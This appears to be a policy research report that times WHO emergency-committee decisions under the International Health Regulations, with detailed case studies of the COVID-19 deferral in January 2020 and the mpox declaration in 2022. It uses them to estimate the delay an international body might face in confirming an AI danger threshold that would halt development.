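# How long WHO emergency committees take to reach a declaration, and what that implies for confirming an AI trigger

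## How WHO decides that an outbreak is an international emergency

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, can declare that an outbreak in one country is an emergency for all countries, formally a "public health emergency of international concern" (PHEIC). It does this under the International Health Regulations (IHR), a 2005 treaty on how states and WHO report and respond to health threats that cross borders. Only WHO's Director-General can make the declaration, normally after taking advice from a group of outside experts called the Emergency Committee.

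If governments agree in advance to halt AI development once an international body confirms that a system has crossed a danger line (an AI trigger), such as a measured capability or pace of progress, development will continue until that body decides, which may be well after the crossing. WHO has made roughly similar confirmations since 2009, and its public, dated decisions give some basis for estimating how long that gap might be.

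### What counts as an emergency

The treaty text, WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2005), defines a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that poses a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and potentially requires "a coordinated international response". WHO's question-and-answer page, *Emergencies* (2019), describes it more plainly as a serious, sudden, unusual or unexpected situation that has implications beyond the affected state's border and may need immediate international action.

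The definition does not include a case count, death toll or growth rate. Two of its three parts concern the future (a risk and a possible need), so a Director-General can find them met while an outbreak is still small or poorly understood. When WHO declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda in May 2026, laboratories had confirmed eight cases in the Congolese province at the centre of the outbreak. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the statement announcing that decision, lists uncertainty about the true number of infections among the reasons for calling the event extraordinary.

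WHO's own staff sometimes word the third part more strictly. *Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions* (Dolea, 2023), a set of slides from the secretariat that runs the procedure, has "requires" where the treaty has "potentially require". This may just be shorthand. But the treaty requires only a possible need, and an official who waits for an actual need will declare later.

### From a first report to the decision to convene

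Governments make the first assessment. Annex 2 of the Regulations contains a flow chart, the "decision instrument", with four questions: whether the event's impact on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. WHO can also act on reports from other sources, but it must then ask the state concerned to verify them. The state has 24 hours to reply and provide the public health information it has.

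WHO staff then verify the event and carry out a rapid risk assessment. According to Dolea, staff now consider in every such assessment whether to refer the event to an Emergency Committee. Governments have 24-hour deadlines, but the articles on the determination (Article 12) and the committee (Articles 48 and 49) set no deadline for the Director-General to call a meeting. After WHO learns of an event, the Director-General can therefore wait as long as he or she thinks right before convening a committee.

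### Five considerations and two routes

A formal decision either way, that an event is or is not a PHEIC, is a determination. A declaration is a positive determination made public. Under Article 12, the Director-General must consider five things before making one:

1. the information that the affected state or states have provided;
2. the decision instrument in Annex 2;
3. the advice of the Emergency Committee;
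4. scientific principles, the available evidence and other relevant information;
5. an assessment of the risk to human health, of the risk of international spread, and of the risk of interference with international traffic.

The article does not weight or rank the five considerations, one of which is the committee's advice. The second is the flow chart that governments use to decide whether to notify WHO. Most candidate emergencies will already have passed it, so it can hardly settle the matter by itself. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus went through all five considerations when he announced his decision on mpox at a press conference in July 2022 (transcript in WHO 2022).

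Article 12 then provides two routes. Both begin when the Director-General considers, based on WHO's assessment, that a PHEIC is occurring. The Director-General must consult the affected state about this view, which the article calls a "preliminary determination".

If the state agrees that there is an emergency, paragraph 2 requires the Director-General to seek the committee's views "on appropriate temporary recommendations", meaning the advice to governments that accompanies a declaration. Paragraph 2 does not require the Director-General to ask the committee whether there is an emergency, since only the Director-General and the state had to agree on that, and they have.

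If the Director-General and the state do not agree within 48 hours, paragraph 3 requires the procedure in Article 49. The committee meets, the state can present its case, the committee sends its views to the Director-General, and the Director-General makes the final determination. An objecting government can therefore force a committee review but cannot veto the outcome.

The 48-hour limit applies only to the talks with the affected state. Once those talks have failed, the Regulations set no deadline for the committee to meet or to finish its work.

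When the affected state agrees that there is an emergency, the treaty does not clearly require a committee meeting before the declaration. Paragraph 4 still lists the committee's advice among the things the Director-General "shall consider", which is awkward if the committee has not yet met. In May 2026 WHO treated the state's agreement as enough. Tedros declared the Ebola emergency under paragraph 2 and convened the committee afterwards, for the first time in WHO's history according to Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat*. For some seventeen years before that, a committee had met before every declaration. Article 48 allows for that order too, because it lets the Director-General ask the committee whether an event is a PHEIC at all, and the flow chart of normal practice in Dolea's slides runs from the risk assessment to the possible convening of a committee.

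### Who sits on the committee and what happens in a meeting

The Director-General picks a committee for each event rather than keeping a standing one. Members come from the Director-General's roster of experts, which includes one member at the request of each state that is party to the Regulations, or from WHO's other expert panels. Under Article 48, the Director-General selects them for their expertise and experience, with due regard to geographical balance, and at least one should be an expert nominated by an affected state. The Director-General can add technical advisers, who need not be on the roster. WHO says it does not pay members, and it publishes their names, job titles and possible conflicts of interest.

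Committees vary in size. Dolea lists 11 members and one adviser for polio, 16 members and eight advisers for mpox, and 18 members and 12 advisers for COVID-19. The pool of experts is not huge. Helen Rees, Rose Leke and John Mackenzie appear on both the polio and COVID-19 lists.

Under Article 49, the Director-General gives the committee the agenda, the relevant information and any draft recommendations. The Director-General must also invite the affected state to present its views, with as much notice as necessary, but the state may not ask to postpone the meeting for this purpose. This bar on postponement is one of the few provisions in this part of the treaty that guard against delay. Committees may meet by telephone, by video or in writing. Dolea reported in 2023 that they had met only on Zoom since COVID-19, with documents in a shared online folder and a check on confidentiality and conflicts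 of interest before each meeting.

Emergency committee meetings last only hours. The committee's second meeting on the 2026 Ebola epidemic ran from noon to 5 p.m. on 18 August, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Tedros issued the resulting recommendations six days later. So when a committee takes weeks to advise that an outbreak is an emergency, that time passes between meetings.

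Emergency Committee members do not vote. Tedros told reporters in 2022 that the committee goes round the table to find out where the majority stands. He said a vote would mean that the committee was deciding, and "the committee doesn't decide". His account matches the Regulations. Article 51 prescribes majority votes for the Review Committee, which advises on how the treaty is working, but the articles on the Emergency Committee contain no such rule. Under those articles, a brief summary report goes to the Director-General, who "shall make the final determination".

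Committee members also do not have to agree. A review of how the Regulations worked during COVID-19 recommended that WHO not require consensus and that it note any division in the committee's report. Dolea writes that WHO now includes divergent views in the report without naming who held them.

The committee is therefore advisory in law, but in practice its advice has carried more weight. Mike Ryan, then the head of WHO's emergencies programme, said at the same press conference that the Director-General always listens to the committee and tries to concur with it. Because the Director-General prefers not to contradict the committee, it can delay a decision that it has no power to block.

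### What a declaration sets off

Once the Director-General determines that a PHEIC is occurring, Article 15 requires him to issue temporary recommendations. These are "non-binding advice" on measures such as screening travellers, isolating patients or keeping borders open. They lapse after three months unless he extends them, which is why committees reconvene at least that often. The recommendations for the 2026 Ebola emergency, in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), give progressively lighter advice to three groups: countries where the virus has been detected, countries that share a land border with them, and all other countries.

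A declaration puts pressure on governments and gives them a common plan, but they don't have to comply, so it doesn't halt anything by itself. The British government stressed to Parliament, in the Department of Health and Social Care's *International Health Regulations amendments* (2025), that member states determine their own domestic response.

Above the PHEIC there is now a second level, the pandemic emergency. It is a PHEIC that a communicable disease has caused and that meets four further conditions, all of them together:

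- it has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it is exceeding the capacity of health systems in those states, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves the whole of government and the whole of society.

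The Director-General decides on the new level as part of the same procedure. After determining that an event is a PHEIC, he must decide, from the same five considerations, whether it is also a pandemic emergency. In May 2026 and again in August, he determined that Ebola was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency.

### What the 2024 amendments changed

WHO's member states introduced the pandemic emergency in amendments that they adopted on 1 June 2024 and that took effect on 19 September 2025. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows the old and new wording together, and the changes to Article 12 are modest. Besides adding the new level, the amendments replace the state where an event "arises" with the state or states where it "is occurring". On a natural reading, the Director-General must now consult every affected government, and disagreement from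 one is enough to prevent the Director-General from using the route that requires agreement.

The amendments also made smaller changes to the committee, which now falls expressly under WHO's general rules for expert panels. The Director-General must send states the committee's composition and the evidence behind the recommendations, along with the committee's views. The resolution that adopted the amendments, WHO's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, also calls for a risk assessment approach that would inform future determinations and be open to regular review with member states.

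The parts that stayed the same matter more for speed. Apart from the change from one state to several, the 48-hour clause is unchanged. The five considerations remain, and there is still no deadline for convening a committee or reaching a determination. Member states also rejected a proposed alert for events short of a PHEIC.

The new text applies to 182 of 196 parties, according to WHO's overview page *International Health Regulations*. Eleven states, including the United States, had rejected the amendments, and the earlier text applies to each of them until it withdraws its rejection. The amendments were due to take effect a year later, in September 2026, for Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia.

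### Three intervals

In this report, the delay starts at the first alert, the date on which WHO first received or circulated a report of the event. The convening lag is the time from the first alert to the first committee meeting, and the deliberation time is the time from that meeting to the declaration. Confirmation time is the sum of the two.

```
first alert           first committee meeting        declaration
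     |--------------------------|-------------------------|
     |      convening lag       |    deliberation time    |
     |------------------ confirmation time ---------------|
```

In an invented outbreak, the first alert comes on day 0, the committee first meets on day 20 and the Director-General declares an emergency on day 27. The convening lag is 20 days and the deliberation time is 7 days, which add up to a confirmation time of 27 days. If the Director-General had instead declared on day 18, before the day-20 meeting, the deliberation time would be minus 2 days, and the two figures would still add up to the confirmation time of 18 days.

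These intervals exclude the time before WHO is told of an outbreak, which may be weeks. They also exclude events that never led to a declaration. By Dolea's count, Director-Generals had convened committees for ten events by mid-2023 and declared an emergency in seven. The other three were the respiratory disease MERS, yellow fever, and a 2018 Ebola outbreak in the Congolese province of Équateur. Their deliberation time has no end point because no declaration followed.

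Governments also receive a warning before the declaration. WHO announces on a restricted site for national authorities that it is convening a committee, and Dolea's slides call this announcement an "alert". A health ministry can start preparing at that point. A halt that takes effect only on confirmation could not start until the equivalent of the declaration, so the declaration date is the relevant one for an AI trigger.

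## Deferral by a divided committee: COVID-19 in January 2020

WHO took 30 days to declare COVID-19 an emergency after the first alert, and the Emergency Committee was in session for less than 13 hours of that time. The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and advised against a declaration. It met again on 30 January and advised in favour, and Tedros declared the emergency the same day. The convening lag, from the alert to the first meeting, was 22 days, and the deliberation time, from the first meeting to the declaration, was eight days.

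### The 22 days before the first meeting

WHO learned of the outbreak by three routes on 31 December 2019, according to *COVID-19* (2021), the main report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the international response. Taiwan's disease control agency emailed WHO to ask about media reports. WHO headquarters found a translated news article through software that scans public sources. That afternoon, WHO's office in China noticed a bulletin from the Wuhan health commission about 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown origin. None of the three was a formal notification by the Chinese government, but 31 December can still be used as the date of the first alert. WHO alerted all governments on 5 January.

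WHO asked China for more information on 1 January and for formal verification on 3 January, when Chinese officials briefed it on 44 cases. Thailand confirmed a case in a traveller from Wuhan on 13 January. The next day, according to a Carnegie Endowment timeline (2020), WHO was still endorsing the Chinese authorities' preliminary finding of no clear evidence that the virus spread between people. Chinese experts confirmed human-to-human transmission on national television on 20 January, and the committee met two days later.

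In its *Second report on progress* (2021), quoted in The Journal (2021), the Panel wrote that it was not clear why the committee had not met before the third week of January. In its main report, the Panel wrote that WHO should assume a new respiratory pathogen is spreading between people unless the evidence specifically indicates otherwise. This rule might have shortened the wait, because under it the Thai case would have been a strong reason to call the committee about nine days before it met.

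### Under 13 hours of meetings in eight days

WHO (2020) lists the hours of the sessions on 22 and 23 January, which WHO counts as one meeting, and WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency* (2020) lists the hours of the 30 January session.

| Session | Geneva time | Length | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January | 12:00 to 16:30 | 4 h 30 min | Not an emergency |
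| 23 January | 12:00 to 15:10 | 3 h 10 min | Not an emergency |
| 30 January | 13:30 to 18:35 | 5 h 5 min | An emergency |
| Total | | 12 h 45 min | |

The last session closed 198 hours and 35 minutes after the first one opened. The committee met for about 6% of that time. Most of the rest was a single gap of six days and 22 hours between the second and third sessions.

That gap could have been shorter. The committee offered to meet again "in approximately ten days' time", or earlier if the Director-General thought it necessary. Tedros told reporters that he could recall it whenever circumstances changed: "It could be in a day, it could be in a couple". He had already reconvened the committee quickly once. On 22 January the members suggested meeting again within days, and he called them back in under 20 hours because the authorities in Wuhan had announced new containment measures.

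Tedros and senior staff met President Xi Jinping in Beijing the following week (UN News, 2020). An Associated Press investigation, published in Hong Kong by The Standard as *Virus genome wrapped in secrecy*, found that the committee's concern had prompted the trip. The committee met again after Tedros returned. The wait therefore came partly from a decision to gather information in person in China before asking the experts again.

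### Why the committee held back

On 22 January the committee's chair, Didier Houssin, told reporters that the members were split. A journalist from *Science* asked why they were hesitating when the outbreak seemed to meet the criteria for an emergency that Mike Ryan had just listed. Houssin answered that the information from China on severity and transmissibility was still too imprecise (Rev, *World Health Organization Coronavirus Update Transcript*, 2020). Tedros said that "to proceed, we need more information".

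Some of that information arrived overnight. At the same press conference, Maria Van Kerkhove, a WHO disease specialist, said WHO had seen no evidence of third- or fourth-generation cases, meaning chains of infection several people long. The next day Chinese officials reported fourth-generation cases in Wuhan and second-generation cases elsewhere, along with 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths. The committee also saw a preliminary estimate that each infected person was infecting between 1.4 and 2.5 others, and its members split again.

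According to WHO's statement, several members thought it too early to declare an emergency, "given its restrictive and binary nature". "Binary" means that the members could advise only yes or no, and they asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. WHO did not explain "restrictive", but the members probably had in mind the damage that a declaration can do to travel and trade.

Press reports add two more reasons. The *New York Times*, cited in KFF's news round-up *WHO Committee Declines To Declare Novel Coronavirus International Public Health Emergency*, reported that members opposed to a declaration pointed to the limited number of cases outside China and China's efforts to contain the virus. China had taken the drastic step of closing public transport in Wuhan, which might have stopped the outbreak at its source, but nobody could yet know whether it would.

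The small number of cases abroad is a weaker reason, because the treaty requires only a risk of international spread, and the virus had already reached Thailand, Japan and South Korea. Ryan had set a stricter test at the press conference, saying that a case moving to another country might not be enough and that whether the virus then spread locally could matter. A committee that applies this test has to wait until the virus is spreading in another country, although it is supposed to warn of that risk beforehand.

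The committee's split had the same effect as a decision against declaring an emergency. WHO did not publish how many members were on each side, and its statement records both "divergent views" and advice that the event was not an emergency. Tedros had the legal power to declare one anyway, as he did for mpox in 2022, but in January 2020 he followed the advice.

### What had changed by 30 January

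A week later the advice in favour was nearly unanimous, according to CIDRAP's *WHO declares nCoV public health emergency amid virus spread*, a report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The evidence before the committee had changed as follows:

| | 23 January | 30 January |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases in China | 557 | 7,711 |
| Deaths in China | 17 | 170 |
| Share of confirmed cases that were severe | 25% | 18% |
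| Countries outside China with spread between people | none mentioned | 3 |

China also had 12,167 suspected cases by then. Outside China, WHO's secretariat counted 83 cases in 18 countries, including seven in people who had not travelled to China.

Other counts from the same days differ slightly, but not enough to change the account given here. The Panel gives 830 cases in China for 23 January, a figure probably taken later in the day, and at least four countries with local spread by 30 January. Tedros gave 98 cases abroad when he announced the declaration, while WHO's *Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Situation Report* (2020) listed 82 that morning.

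Houssin gave three reasons for the committee's change of mind: the rapid rise in cases in China, the growing number of affected countries, and the questionable travel restrictions that some governments had imposed. Travel restrictions may seem an odd reason to declare an emergency, but governments were already refusing visas and closing borders, and a declaration would let WHO formally advise them against it. The members had asked for better information on severity, but this does not seem to have been what changed their minds. The share of severe cases had fallen, as had deaths, from about 3% to about 2% of confirmed cases. Cases abroad were still only about 1% of the total.

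### How much the outbreak grew in the week

The reported figures give a very short doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double:

```
growth in 7 days    = 7,711 / 557     = 13.8-fold
number of doublings = log2(13.8)      = 3.79
doubling time       = 7 days / 3.79   = 1.85 days
```

Infections almost certainly did not grow that fast. Confirmed cases include only infected people whom a laboratory has tested, and in late January China was expanding its testing while the virus spread. Chinese scientists had developed a test by 10 January, only weeks earlier. As laboratories work through a backlog, people who fell ill one or two weeks earlier enter the count together, so confirmed cases rise faster than infections. The backlog was still large on 30 January, when suspected cases outnumbered confirmed ones.

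The committee's estimate of transmission supports the same conclusion. Even if each infected person infected 2.5 others, the top of the range, a 13.8-fold rise in a week would require a new generation of infections about every two and a half days, which is implausibly fast for this virus. Growth in reported cases was also slowing by the end of the week. In the last daily update before the declaration, CIDRAP reported 1,737 new cases in China, a rise of 29%, equivalent to a doubling time of 2.7 days.

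Data from a longer period give a still lower estimate of growth. The Associated Press investigation, which Fortune (2020) also carried, reported that the outbreak grew between 100- and 200-fold from 2 to 30 January, a doubling time of roughly four days (3.7 to 4.2). At this pace, infections would have risen three- to four-fold in the week between meetings. This is a four-week average, and the closure of Wuhan may have slowed the spread towards the end, but it is a better guide than the 13.8-fold rise in the case count. The choice between the two series changes the estimate of growth missed during the committee's delay by a factor of about four.

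### What the reviews concluded

The Independent Panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, the day of the first session. Its argument is somewhat weak, because the criteria it lists just beforehand come from the decision instrument and only determine whether a government must notify WHO. But the conclusion also holds under the treaty's definition of an emergency, because the virus was new, was passing between people and had already crossed several borders.

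The Panel, co-chaired by former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark, criticized the whole period from the first reports to the declaration, as well as the one week. Global Issues' *Top COVID probe urges bold overhaul of pandemic prevention measures* (2021) quotes its statement that this period "was too long". The Panel blamed the rules more than the people. It wrote that the Regulations "serve to constrain rather than facilitate rapid action", because they require step-by-step verification and confidentiality and put more weight on what governments should not do than on what they should. In its view, information about the outbreak spread at the speed of the internet and the virus spread about as fast, while the official procedure was much slower.

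The separate review of the Regulations made a recommendation that is more relevant to the deferral, which is that WHO record divisions among the members. If WHO had done so in January, Tedros would have received a written account of both positions on the first day and could have chosen between them, though he might still have chosen to wait.

### The case for waiting

Defenders of the deferral can point out that very little depended on a formal declaration. Ryan said on 22 January that public health action does not start with a declaration and was already under way. WHO had activated its emergency management system on 31 December 2019. It had also alerted governments, published guidance and brought together networks of experts on testing and treatment.

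The two statements support him. On 23 January, the committee advised against a declaration but told all countries to prepare for containment, with active surveillance, early detection, isolation and contact tracing. It gave the same advice in the same words on 30 January, so health ministries had access to it a week before WHO declared the emergency.

Declaring too early could also have done harm. Ryan described the Regulations as a balance between containing disease and avoiding unnecessary interference with travel and trade. If a declaration had led countries to close their borders to China, and the Wuhan measures had then contained the outbreak, governments would have had less reason to report the next outbreak promptly. WHO also needed China's cooperation to learn anything about the outbreak, since nearly all the cases were there. WHO has continued to defend its timing, and UN News (2026)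 repeated WHO's point that there were fewer than 100 cases and no deaths outside China when it made the declaration.

This is a weak argument for waiting. If the declaration added nothing to the advice, making it would have done little harm, and the members who called it "restrictive" were wrong. Any benefit it did add, such as political urgency, was delayed by a week. A better argument is that on 23 January a few more days could be expected to show whether the virus was spreading in other countries, and they did. But the members were uncertain how bad the outbreak was, and the Panel argued that uncertainty about a fast-spreading virus is a reason to act early.

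### Evidence of political pressure

Some critics, including the US government, think the committee waited because of China. When the US left WHO in January 2026, its health department (HHS) accused WHO, in *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), of losing "critical weeks" by delaying the declaration and of failing to show independence from political influence. The Carnegie Endowment's 2020 commentary also argued that Tedros was biased towards taking Chinese statements at face value and so delayed the international response.

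The most direct allegations come from intelligence agencies. In May 2020, *Newsweek* reported, in an article that KFF summarised, that according to a CIA report China had threatened to stop cooperating with WHO's investigation if WHO declared an emergency. Two US intelligence officials confirmed the report's contents to the magazine. An earlier German intelligence claim concerned an alleged conversation between Xi and Tedros on 21 January, the day before the committee first met. According to The Week's *COVID-19* (2020), WHO called that claim "unfounded" and "untrue" and said the two men had never spoken by telephone. Neither agency's evidence is public, and even if China did make a threat, that would not show that the threat worked.

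Journalists found better evidence of a milder influence. The Associated Press reported that WHO staff complained privately about missing Chinese data while the organisation praised China in public, probably to secure more information. Staff debated how to press for patient data and gene sequences without losing access. In the second week of January, Ryan told colleagues that it was time to "shift gears" and apply more pressure. The AP also found that WHO's experts sincerely admired the work of Chinese scientists, so the praise was not all tactical. A Reuters report carried by The Japan Times (2020) described Tedros returning from Beijing in late January determined to praise China's leaders, although several advisers suggested that he tone it down.

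This is good evidence that WHO depended on China and that the dependence affected what its leaders said. It is much weaker evidence about the committee, whose members were outside experts and were divided. Chinese officials did present the data at all three of the committee's sessions, as the Regulations allow, and the containment measures they described became one of the reasons for waiting. WHO also clearly took care over how Beijing would receive the decision. In its statement of 30 January, the committee asked readers to see the declaration "in the spirit of support and appreciation for China". *WHO declares coronavirus outbreak a global public health emergency* (Ravelo, 2020) quotes Tedros stressing that it was "not a vote of no confidence in China".

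Still, WHO declared the emergency two or three days after the Beijing trip, sooner than the committee had proposed to meet again. Anyone who argues that Chinese pressure caused the deferral has to explain why it stopped working so quickly. The Panel's report did not specifically blame China or Tedros, which Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law, called a weakness, according to Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (2021).

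### Whether an earlier declaration would have helped

Most governments did little after the declaration on 30 January, which suggests they would also have done little after a declaration on 23 January. The Panel found that only a minority of countries put comprehensive measures in place in response to the declaration. A "strikingly large number" waited until March, when WHO had begun to call the outbreak a pandemic and many of them had hospitals filling with cases. The word "pandemic" had no legal meaning under the Regulations at the time, but it drew a stronger response than the declaration. WHO first used it for COVID-19 on 11 March, 41 days after the declaration, when there were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries.

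The Panel called February 2020 "a lost month" and gave two explanations. Governments did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond to it, and while the consequences were uncertain, waiting looked less burdensome than acting. Declaring a week sooner would not have solved either problem. If anything, governments would have had less evidence, with 557 confirmed cases instead of 7,711.

A public inquiry led by Heather Hallett, a former judge, has examined the British record in unusual detail. The prime minister did not chair a meeting of COBRA, the government's emergency committee, until 2 March, according to The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine. The government announced its first stringent restrictions on 16 March and a lockdown on 23 March, 53 days after the WHO declaration. In *Module 2 Report*, Hallett also calls February a lost month for all four governments of the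 United Kingdom. She places the missed warning at the point when scientific advisers knew that the virus had left China and was causing far more serious illness there than official figures showed. Her summary of what should have prompted action does not mention WHO's declaration.

Hallett also reports an estimate that locking down one week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000. But that estimate concerns a delay to a measure that directly reduced infections. The WHO committee's week of delay came almost two months earlier, and the declaration that ended it did not oblige the British government to act by any deadline.

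Some countries reacted early. The Panel credits several in Asia and the Pacific, including South Korea, Singapore, Thailand, Viet Nam and New Zealand, with aggressive containment, and it found that experience of the 2003 SARS epidemic had prepared the most affected countries in the region. A few governments acted before they had any confirmed cases. An earlier declaration might have brought some measures forward by days in countries that were ready to act. But others had acted without one, and not always in the way WHO wanted. Russia, for example, had closed its land border with China by 30 January. A declaration was neither necessary nor sufficient for a government to act, and declaring on 23 January would probably have done little to change the course of the pandemic.

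If confirming an AI trigger made a halt binding and governments complied, there would be no equivalent of February 2020. A week between meetings would still allow a full week of further development. But confirmation would also be far more "restrictive" than anything WHO's experts had to consider, and several of them thought the evidence on 23 January didn't justify advising even a non-binding declaration.

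## Declaration without the committee's agreement: mpox in 2022

On 23 July 2022 Tedros declared an international emergency over mpox, although nine of the 15 Emergency Committee members who had met two days earlier opposed it. In January 2020 he had followed a divided committee's advice and waited. No Director-General had previously made a declaration without the committee's endorsement, according to *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency* (2022), a *Science* news story that the European AIDS Treatment Group (EATG) reposted.

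Mpox, then called monkeypox, is a milder relative of smallpox that causes fever and a rash and spreads mainly through close contact. It had circulated for decades in parts of West and Central Africa, where people caught it from animals and sometimes infected others at home. In May 2022 it began to appear in many countries that had never reported it, mostly among men who have sex with men.

### The 77 days from alert to declaration

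Dolea dates the first alert to 7 May, when the United Kingdom notified WHO that the virus had arrived there from Nigeria. WHO began posting alerts for governments on its restricted site on 11 May, according to WHO's *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* (2022). On 14 June, Tedros announced that the committee would meet on 23 June (Prater, *WHO to convene emergency committee on monkeypox*, 2022).

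| Step | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First alert to announcement of a meeting | 7 May to 14 June | 38 |
| Announcement to first meeting | 14 to 23 June | 9 |
| First meeting to second meeting | 23 June to 21 July | 28 |
| Second meeting to declaration | 21 to 23 July | 2 |
| Confirmation time | 7 May to 23 July | 77 |

The convening lag was therefore 47 days, and the deliberation time was 30 days. The convening lag would be 43 days if counted from WHO's first posting to governments instead of the British notification.

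The first meeting lasted five hours and the second seven, together less than 2% of the deliberation time. The committee itself had advised WHO to wait and review the event "after a few weeks", when more information would be available. On 25 June, Tedros accepted its advice against a declaration. Four days later he said he would reconvene the members "as soon as possible", but WHO would not give a date (Prater, 2022, *WHO monkeypox emergency committee to reconvene 'as soon as possible'*). On 6 July he named the week of 18 July, or "sooner, if needed" (Devex, *What is a public health emergency?*). The meeting was held 15 days after that announcement, although members could join by video from home.

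### Growth between June and July

WHO had received reports of 3,040 cases from 47 countries by the committee's first meeting. It had received reports of more than 16,000 from 75 countries and territories by the time Tedros declared the emergency 30 days later.

```
growth in 30 days   = 16,000 / 3,040   = 5.26-fold
number of doublings = log2(5.26)       = 2.40
doubling time       = 30 days / 2.40   = 12.5 days
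```

A second pair of WHO counts gives a similar doubling time of 13.4 days. *WHO Will Reconsider Declaring Monkeypox a Health Emergency in 21 Days* (Cullinan, 2022) reported 3,413 confirmed cases between 1 January and 22 June. WHO (2022) gave the committee a total of 14,533 cases, including probable ones, between 1 January and 20 July. Tedros thought it highly likely that countries were missing a significant number of cases because testing was difficult, so the totals are too low, but this biases the growth rate only if the share of missed cases changed.

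WHO's July report mistakenly places the 3,040 cases "at the beginning of May 2022". The June report counts them from the beginning of May up to the June meeting. Using the July date would spread the growth over about 11 weeks and give a doubling time of about five weeks, nearly three times the correct figure.

Mpox spread much more slowly than COVID-19, but the wait for a declaration was longer. Reported mpox cases doubled 2.4 times during that wait, while COVID-19 infections probably doubled less than twice during the COVID-19 deferral.

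### The conditions for looking again

In June the committee listed developments, any of which should prompt a reassessment, and it checked for them at its July meeting. One concerned the virus's clades, or genetic branches. The Central African clade is the more dangerous one.

| Condition set on 23 June | Finding on 21 July |
|---|---|
| Faster growth in reported cases within 21 days | Small increase in the growth rate |
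| Cases among sex workers | A limited number |
| Significant spread to and within more countries | Significant change |
| Significant increase in countries where mpox is endemic | Significant change in some of them |
| More cases in vulnerable groups, including children | Limited spread; a few children with no known link to another case |
| Greater severity | Largely unchanged |
| Spread from people back to animals | No data |
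| Genetic changes that make the virus more dangerous | Still under investigation |
| Clusters of a more virulent clade outside West and Central Africa | None reported |

In its July report, WHO listed nine considerations and found that two of them, spread to more countries and growth in endemic countries, had changed significantly. WHO had counted these two as a single condition in its June report, so only one of the original eight conditions had clearly changed.

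Meeting one condition was enough to prompt the reassessment the committee had asked for. But the committee had not agreed that meeting one condition, or even five, would lead it to advise a declaration. When the members reconvened, they went back to the treaty's definition and argued about it from the start. If an AI trigger's preset conditions only obliged a body to meet, that body could likewise reopen the whole question.

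The list did not get the committee to meet again quickly, either. EATG's *WHO declines to label monkeypox a global emergency* (2022), another reposted *Science* story, quotes Gregg Gonsalves, a Yale epidemiologist who advised the committee. He thought that its members had "punted" in June and that some conditions would be met almost immediately. He seems to have been right. On 29 June, six days after the meeting, Tedros said that several children were already infected. The 21-day period applied only to the growth of cases, and any other condition could have justified an earlier meeting, but the committee did not meet until a week after the period had ended.

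The wording was also loose enough for the members to apply a stricter test in July than they had written in June. The June condition on sex workers was the "occurrence" of cases, and some had occurred. The condition on growth was "evidence of an increase", and the July report records evidence of a small one. Read literally, at least four of the nine conditions had been met, but the July report counts only "significant" changes.

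"Rate of growth" could also mean two different things. With the count of just over 6,000 that WHO gave on 6 July, the month divides as follows:

| | 23 June to 6 July | 6 to 23 July |
|---|---|---|
| New reported cases per day | about 230 | about 590 |
| Doubling time | about 13 days | about 12 days |

The number of new cases per day had more than doubled, while the percentage growth rate had barely changed. A member who looked at daily cases would say the condition was plainly met, but one who looked at the growth rate would call it a small change, perhaps within the error of data in which the committee had only moderate confidence.

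Better drafting would have removed some of these problems, but the committee would still have disagreed, because several members opposed a declaration for reasons that none of the conditions covered.

### Whether the outbreak met the criteria

WHO published separate lists of the July arguments for and against a declaration, without naming the members who made them. Both lists mix arguments about whether the outbreak met the treaty's definition of an emergency with arguments about what a declaration would do.

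Members in favour argued that the outbreak met all three parts of the definition. Cases were rising in a growing number of countries, the symptoms differed from those doctors knew, and nobody fully understood how the virus was now spreading. They also worried that mpox could become permanently established around the world, because immunity had fallen after smallpox vaccination ended.

Opponents answered that WHO's own risk assessment had not changed since June and was still "moderate" for the world and "high" for Europe. Most cases were in 12 countries in Europe and the Americas, where opponents saw no exponential growth and some early signs of decline. Almost all the patients were men with multiple male partners, so health services could focus on one group. The disease also seemed mild. WHO had recorded one death among 3,040 cases in June and five among 14,533 in July, about one in 3,000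 both times.

The claim about exponential growth is hard to reconcile with the data the committee had just seen. WHO staff presented estimates of the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one patient infects in a population without immunity. The estimates were 1.8 for Spain, 1.6 for the United Kingdom and 1.4 for Portugal. The average time between the start of one patient's symptoms and the start of symptoms in the person they infected was 9.8 days. By a rough calculation, those numbers imply doubling times of about 12, 14 and 20 days respectively. Cases were indeed falling in Spain by July, but reporting delays made the latest Spanish data incomplete.

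The other objections are better supported, but most of them concern how severe the outbreak was, and the definition has no threshold for deaths or for the share of the population affected. The committee had also come close to accepting all three parts of the definition in June. While advising against a declaration, it had called many aspects of the outbreak unusual, noted that the response required international collaboration, and "unanimously acknowledged the emergency nature of the event".

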